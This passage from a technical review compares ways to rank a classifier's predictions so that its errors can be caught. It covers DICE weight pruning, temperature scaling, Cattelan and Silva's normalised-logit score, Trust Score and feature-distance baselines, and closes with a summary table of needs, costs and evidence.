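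To reduce noise in the output, DICE sets to zero the last-layer weights that contribute least to the logits. Feature $j$ contributes $W_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ to the logit for class $k$, so a weight contributes little if it is small or if its feature is usually near zero.

Removing small weights could reduce the noise in a logit by a larger proportion than the logit itself. Suppose a logit depends on 100 features, all equal to 1. Twenty have weights of 0.5 and eighty have weights of 0.01, and each weight has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The logit is 10.8, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Removing the eighty small weights lowers the logit by 7%, to 10, and the noise by more than half, to 0.22.

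Removing small weights helps little unless their features are active, because a weight whose feature is near zero adds almost no noise to the logit. Removing these weights may also discard the fine differences that separate a doubtful prediction from a safe one.

DICE was designed to detect unfamiliar inputs, so good results on that task don't show that it ranks errors on familiar inputs better. ViM was designed for the same task, and in Xia and Bouganis's tests it ranked errors on familiar images worse than maximum softmax probability did.

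### What one temperature can do

With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the order of softmax confidences. If $m$ is the predicted class's logit minus the other one, the confidence is

$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m/T}}$$

This rises with $m$ at every positive temperature $T$, so the image with the larger margin always ranks higher.

With more classes, each rival adds its own term. If $g_j$ is the gap between the top logit and the logit for class $j$, then

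$$p_{\max} = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq\hat{y}} e^{-g_j/T}}$$

This is why temperature reversed the order in the earlier example of one serious rival and ten weak ones. The order can also reverse with only three classes. In an example from Rabanser and Papernot, logits of −2, −3 and −3 give a higher confidence than logits of 0, −0.1 and −3 at $T=1$ (0.576 compared with 0.512) but a lower one at $T=3$ (0.411 compared with 0.428).

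They argue that such swaps are very rare because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But once the temperature passes such a point, the two images stay in reversed order unless their confidence curves cross again. The number of swaps therefore depends on how many pairs of curves cross between the original temperature and the new one.

Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, found that these swaps can make a large difference. They tested 84 pretrained classifiers on ImageNet over ten random splits, each with 5,000 labelled images for tuning each score and 45,000 for evaluating it. People usually choose the temperature that best fits the probabilities to the labels, but Cattelan and Silva also tried choosing the one with the lowest AURC. The table gives the normalised AURC of two of the classifiers, on a scale where the oracle scores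 0 and a random order scores 1.

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
| With the temperature chosen for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| With the temperature chosen for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Top logit minus the runner-up | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Largest normalised logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

A well-chosen temperature removed more than half of the normalised AURC for EfficientNet-V2-XL, but no temperature helped for VGG16. Temperature scaling hardly changed the ranking for Rabanser and Papernot's networks, which may have been more like VGG16. Rabanser and Papernot used ordinary cross-entropy training and chose the temperature for calibration.

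Other calibration methods can make the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot warn against histogram binning, which creates ties by giving every prediction in a range the same score. They also cite work in which vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling consistently lowered the failure AUROC. Both methods transform the logits differently for each class.

### Normalising the logits

The best score for EfficientNet-V2-XL doesn't use the softmax at all. Cattelan and Silva subtract the average logit $\mu$ from every logit and divide by the size of the resulting vector:

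$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \mu}{\lVert z-\mu\rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v\rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The exponent $p$ is the one that gives the lowest AURC on the labelled images. LogitNorm also divides the logits by their length, but during training. The method here works on a trained network and adds almost no computation per prediction. It also works when only the probabilities are available, because their logarithms differ from the logits by a constant, which the subtraction removes.

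An example with 1,000 classes shows why the ordinary softmax can go wrong. In image A, the second-highest logit is 4 below the highest, and the other 998 are 7.9 below the highest. In image B, the second-highest is only 1 below the highest, and the other 998 are 12 below.

| Score | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability, $T=1$ | 0.720 | 0.728 |
| Maximum softmax probability, $T=0.5$ | 0.9995 | 0.881 |
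| Largest normalised logit, $p=5$ | 0.994 | 0.905 |

B is split almost evenly between two classes, but it ranks slightly above A at $T=1$. A's confidence is low only because 998 implausible classes each receive a tiny probability, which add up to about 27%. A lower temperature or a high exponent reduces the influence of those classes, so A ranks above B.

Cattelan and Silva think underconfidence of this kind explains many of the bad rankings, though they are still investigating its causes. They suspect training techniques that soften the labels, such as label smoothing, which trains the network to give some probability to every class. In their tests, networks with highly confident outputs tended to rank predictions better, so overconfidence is a poor general explanation for bad rankings.

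The method gave a clear improvement for 58 of the 84 classifiers. Before the repair, EfficientNet-V2-XL's accepted predictions had an error rate of at least 5% at every coverage. Afterwards, the system could accept 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%.

The remaining 26 classifiers showed no meaningful gain, and for VGG16 the new score was worse than softmax. Cattelan and Silva therefore use the softmax score whenever the new one doesn't improve AURC on the labelled images. Fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to get nearly the full gain on ImageNet, and fewer than 100 were enough on CIFAR-100.

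Most of the gain also remained on ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set, where a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 69.8%. The model could return to 80.8% by accepting only 76.2% of the images when ranked by the softmax score, or 78.7% when ranked by the normalised logit with the exponent chosen on the original data.

The formula can't rank predictions when there are only two classes, as in many medical classifiers. Subtracting the average from two logits that differ by $m$ leaves $m/2$ and $-m/2$. Their $p$-norm is $(m/2)\,2^{1/p}$, so every image with a nonzero margin gets the same score, $2^{-1/p}$. The evidence from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, therefore can't justify using this score on a benign-or-malignant classifier.

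These results also bear on the weight-noise hypothesis. The repaired score uses the same logits, computed with the same weights, as the softmax score it replaces, so most of EfficientNet-V2-XL's ranking problem must have come from how the softmax combined the logits. Normalisation would cancel noise that made every logit 10% larger, but not noise that affected the logits differently. After the repair, a classifier's AURC depended almost entirely on its accuracy, so large differences in weight noise between these networks are unlikely.

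Tuning a score directly for AURC is generally sensible, and Luo and colleagues apply the idea during training by rewarding language models for a better risk-coverage trade-off.

### Distances to training examples

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare the classifier with a modified nearest-neighbour rule. Their Trust Score is a ratio of two distances:

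$$\text{Trust Score}(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

The method measures the distance from an image to a class using the class's training examples, after leaving out those in sparse regions, which may be outliers or mislabeled. An image at a distance of 2 from its predicted class and 6 from the nearest other class scores 3, while one at distances of 5 and 4 scores 0.8. A score below 1 means the image is closer to another class than to its predicted class.

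Jiang and colleagues' Trust Score differs from TRUST in almost every step, despite the similar name. It uses real training examples and compares the predicted class with its closest rival, whereas TRUST creates an altered copy of the test image and measures an angle to it, without using any training image or rival class. The Trust Score also needs no optimisation. For 50,000 training images with 512 features each, a direct search takes about 26 million multiplications per prediction, and the features take up about 100 megabytes.

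Jiang and colleagues report that their score consistently identified correct and incorrect predictions better than the classifier's own confidence. They also prove, under mild assumptions, that a high score means the classifier probably agrees with the best possible classifier. But even the best possible classifier is often wrong on ambiguous images, so a prediction that agrees with it can still be unreliable.

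The Trust Score doesn't address weight noise directly. If its distances are computed from the raw inputs, noise can affect the score only by changing the predicted class. If they are computed from the network's features, noise affects the features of both the test image and the training images, and some of it may cancel.

Later tests of simpler distances are less encouraging. Gogulapati trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured how far each image's features were from the average of its predicted class. Ranking predictions by this distance gave a failure AUROC of 0.822 and an AURC of 0.0185, compared with 0.923 and 0.0086 for maximum softmax probability. The 5,000 most trusted predictions included 48 errors when ranked by distance and 8 when ranked by softmax.

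Combining the scores didn't help either. When Gogulapati fitted a logistic regression on softmax confidence, entropy and distance, 34 of the 5,000 most trusted predictions were wrong. He suggests that the regression is fitted to estimate the probability of an error rather than to rank predictions, and that noise in the distance may have reordered the confident predictions, whose scores are close together. He used only one network and one training run, and didn't test the Trust Score itself.

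Geifman and colleagues tested a score based on distances to an image's 500 nearest neighbours in feature space and found that its usefulness depended on the dataset. Its excess AURC was seven times that of softmax on CIFAR-10 (0.0351 compared with 0.0048) but lower on CIFAR-100 (0.0456 compared with 0.0510). Averaging the distance score over 30 snapshots reduced its excess AURC on CIFAR-10 to 0.0047, about the same as softmax from the final network. The late snapshots had evidently damaged the distance score far more than the softmax score.

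### Needs, costs and evidence

| Method | What it needs | Cost per prediction | Effect on the ranking of errors | Targets weight noise directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise early stopping | snapshots and labelled images | a few passes, after an expensive search | excess AURC 2–18% lower for softmax | no, it avoids late drift |
| Averaging scores over 30 snapshots | snapshots | 30 passes | excess AURC 4–22% lower for softmax, 1–16% for dropout | partly |
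| Averaging weights | late snapshots | one pass | plausible from the noise calculation | yes |
| Flat minima | extra training | one pass | proposed for failure prediction | yes, by making the loss less sensitive |
| DICE | typical feature values from training data | one pass | unclear, since it targets unfamiliar inputs | yes, in the last layer |
| Temperature chosen for AURC | labelled images and at least three classes | one pass | large gain for EfficientNet-V2-XL, none for VGG16 | no |
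| Top logit minus the runner-up | nothing extra | one pass | large gain for EfficientNet-V2-XL, worse for VGG16 | no |
| Largest normalised logit | up to 500 labelled images and at least three classes | one pass | clear gain for 58 of 84 ImageNet classifiers | no, it cancels only a common change of scale |
| Trust Score | training examples | one pass and a nearest-neighbour search | better than the classifier's confidence, according to Jiang and colleagues | no |
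| Distance to the class average | training features | one pass | worse than softmax in Gogulapati's test | no |
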